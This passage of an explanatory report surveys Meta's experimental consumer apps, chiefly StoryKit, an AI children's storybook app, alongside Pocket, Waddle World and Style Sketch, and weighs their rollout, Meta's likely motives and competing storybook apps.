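| Pocket | Makes small games from written requests | Brazil, from June or July | Released in the US in August |
| Waddle World | Combines a virtual pet with a diary | Philippines, from late September | Still only in the Philippines in late October |
| Style Sketch | Suggests outfits from the user's own clothes | Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, from 2 October | Same three countries on 30 October |
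| Story cards | Showed AI-written articles in a feed | A small group of Meta AI users | Dropped in June |
| StoryKit | Makes illustrated children's stories | Mexico and undisclosed countries, from July or earlier | No reported change by 6 December |

Pocket expanded quickly from Brazil to the United States. Blasting News' *Meta lancia 'Pocket' negli USA* (2026) dates the Brazilian release to June and the American one to 20 August. Meta had an advantage because it had hired nearly the entire team behind Gizmo, a similar app, according to Engadget's *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available*. Pocket also has a public feed, so each new user can supply games for the others. StoryKit's books are private, so it gains nothing similar from a larger audience. Pocket's expansion beyond Brazil is therefore weak evidence about StoryKit's chances.

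Meta restricts Waddle World to people over 18, according to Infobae's *Meta lanza app de mascota virtual con IA al estilo Tamagotchi* (2026), although Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*, described it as a children's app. Users describe their day, and a virtual pet turns the account into an illustrated diary entry. Engadget's *Meta's Waddle World is a Tamagotchi-like AI pet app* reports that Meta calls the app a daily journal disguised as a pet. "Aimed at kids" therefore seems to describe the app's looks better than its intended users. StoryKit is also for adults only, but the stories they make with it are for children.

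Style Sketch had more than 50,000 downloads on Google Play by the end of October, according to Tamindir's *Meta Sessizce Yapay Zekalı Kombin Uygulaması Çıkardı* (2026), a Turkish report. Public figures are rare for these tests, and nobody outside Meta knows how many of the people who downloaded the app came back. The iPhone app reached version 14.0 within four weeks of appearing in the App Store. If Meta revises an app that often during a test, later users may be judging a noticeably different product from the one the first users tried.

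The abandoned story cards opened articles, not bedtime stories, and AI produced their topics, text and pictures. One picture reportedly showed two copies of Queen Elizabeth II. A Meta spokesperson called the feature a limited test and said the company would retire it, according to WinBuzzer's *Meta Test For AI Generated Story Cards Raises Labeling Questions Open*. The report doesn't establish whether poor results, bad publicity or an earlier plan led to that decision.

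Even a widely released app may not last. Facebook launched an events app in 2016, renamed it Facebook Local a year later and closed it in 2021, and IRL now revives the idea. Creative Bloq notes that OpenAI's video app, Sora, lasted only six months.

### Whether AI makes these apps easier to build

Hutchinson says Meta is running more experiments because it uses its own AI models to write app code faster. On the July earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more broadly that AI was helping teams develop products more quickly and that he expected it to become "a lot easier to ship new apps". But he gave no measurement of the gain, as Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* (2026) points out.

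The claim is believable and consistent with twelve apps in eleven months, but the count alone is not strong evidence because Meta could also have assigned more people to the work. Some of the apps also had a head start. Forum and Seller draw on existing Facebook services, and Pocket's team had already built Gizmo.

If code has become faster and less expensive to write, a company can test ideas it would once have rejected in a meeting. A StoryKit test may therefore be a smaller commitment than it would have been five years ago. But faster coding doesn't shorten the time it takes to find out whether a filter misses frightening stories or whether families still use the app after three months.

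### StoryKit since July

No report of a wider release or a closure had appeared by 6 December 2026, more than four months after Hall found the app. Meta has most likely either kept the test running or ended it without an announcement.

Technology reporters would probably have noticed an expansion to the United States, because they watch the American App Store closely and had already written about StoryKit. They would be more likely to miss its removal from a few foreign stores or its arrival in another small country. The lack of coverage is therefore better evidence against a large launch than against a closure.

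Saint Lucia, a Caribbean island, may have been one of the undisclosed countries in the test. *Meta тестує додаток для створення казок на ніч зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, links to StoryKit's page in the Saint Lucia App Store, though a store page alone doesn't prove that Meta tested the app there.

### What Meta could gain from a free app

Meta says it is testing StoryKit to learn how parents respond to it. The company has not said whether the app needs to make money or how it would do so.

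Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about 98%. StoryKit, by contrast, is free and has no ads or purchases. Meta has delayed advertising before, launching Threads, its text-based social network, without ads in 2023. Threads now has more than 500 million monthly users, and Meta finished extending ads to it worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Ads inside a children's storybook would be much harder to defend, and nothing suggests that Meta plans them.

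Meta could also sell storybooks by subscription. It recently launched Meta One, a paid package with extra tools and AI features across its apps, and could easily add unlimited storybooks to it. This is speculation, and the direct income would be small by Meta's standards. If a million families paid $12.99 a year, the price of Storyleo, Meta would take in about $13 million, which it earns from advertising in roughly half an hour.

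Commentators have suggested less direct motives. Divya (2026), in *Meta tests StoryKit, an AI app that creates bedtime stories in seconds*, thinks Meta is exploring what AI can do for families. Hutchinson sees Waddle World as a way to make people comfortable with AI tools while Meta gathers data, and Engadget suspects that the app's cuteness is meant to get people to use and train Meta's models. Waddle World's privacy label gives these last two views some support, since Infobae found that it lists audio and other user content under both Meta's own advertising and advertising for third parties. Nobody has shown that Meta uses StoryKit's stories or photos in these ways.

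A simpler explanation is that Meta wants a cheap way to find out whether parents like the idea. If parents like it, Meta could keep StoryKit as a separate app or move storybooks into Meta AI or WhatsApp. Zuckerberg said Meta plans to use its recommendation systems to bring new apps to people likely to be interested, as it did with Threads. For example, a parent who follows children's authors on Instagram might see a suggestion to try StoryKit. The number of downloads from a quiet release could therefore be far lower than the number of people Meta could reach that way.

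Besides Google's Gemini Storybook, several small apps already offer much of what StoryKit does. According to its App Store listing, the free app *My Bedtime Story* lets parents choose the characters, setting and plot, add their own moral and edit the result. *Storly*'s listing describes child profiles, a choice of life lesson and credits for buying more stories. *StorySafari*'s listing advertises printable books and illustrated characters made from photos.

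These companies lack Meta's audience, but they also have no social network where they could show parents ads. Storyleo's privacy label lists only diagnostic data, and My Bedtime Story's lists diagnostic and usage data, none of it linked to the user.
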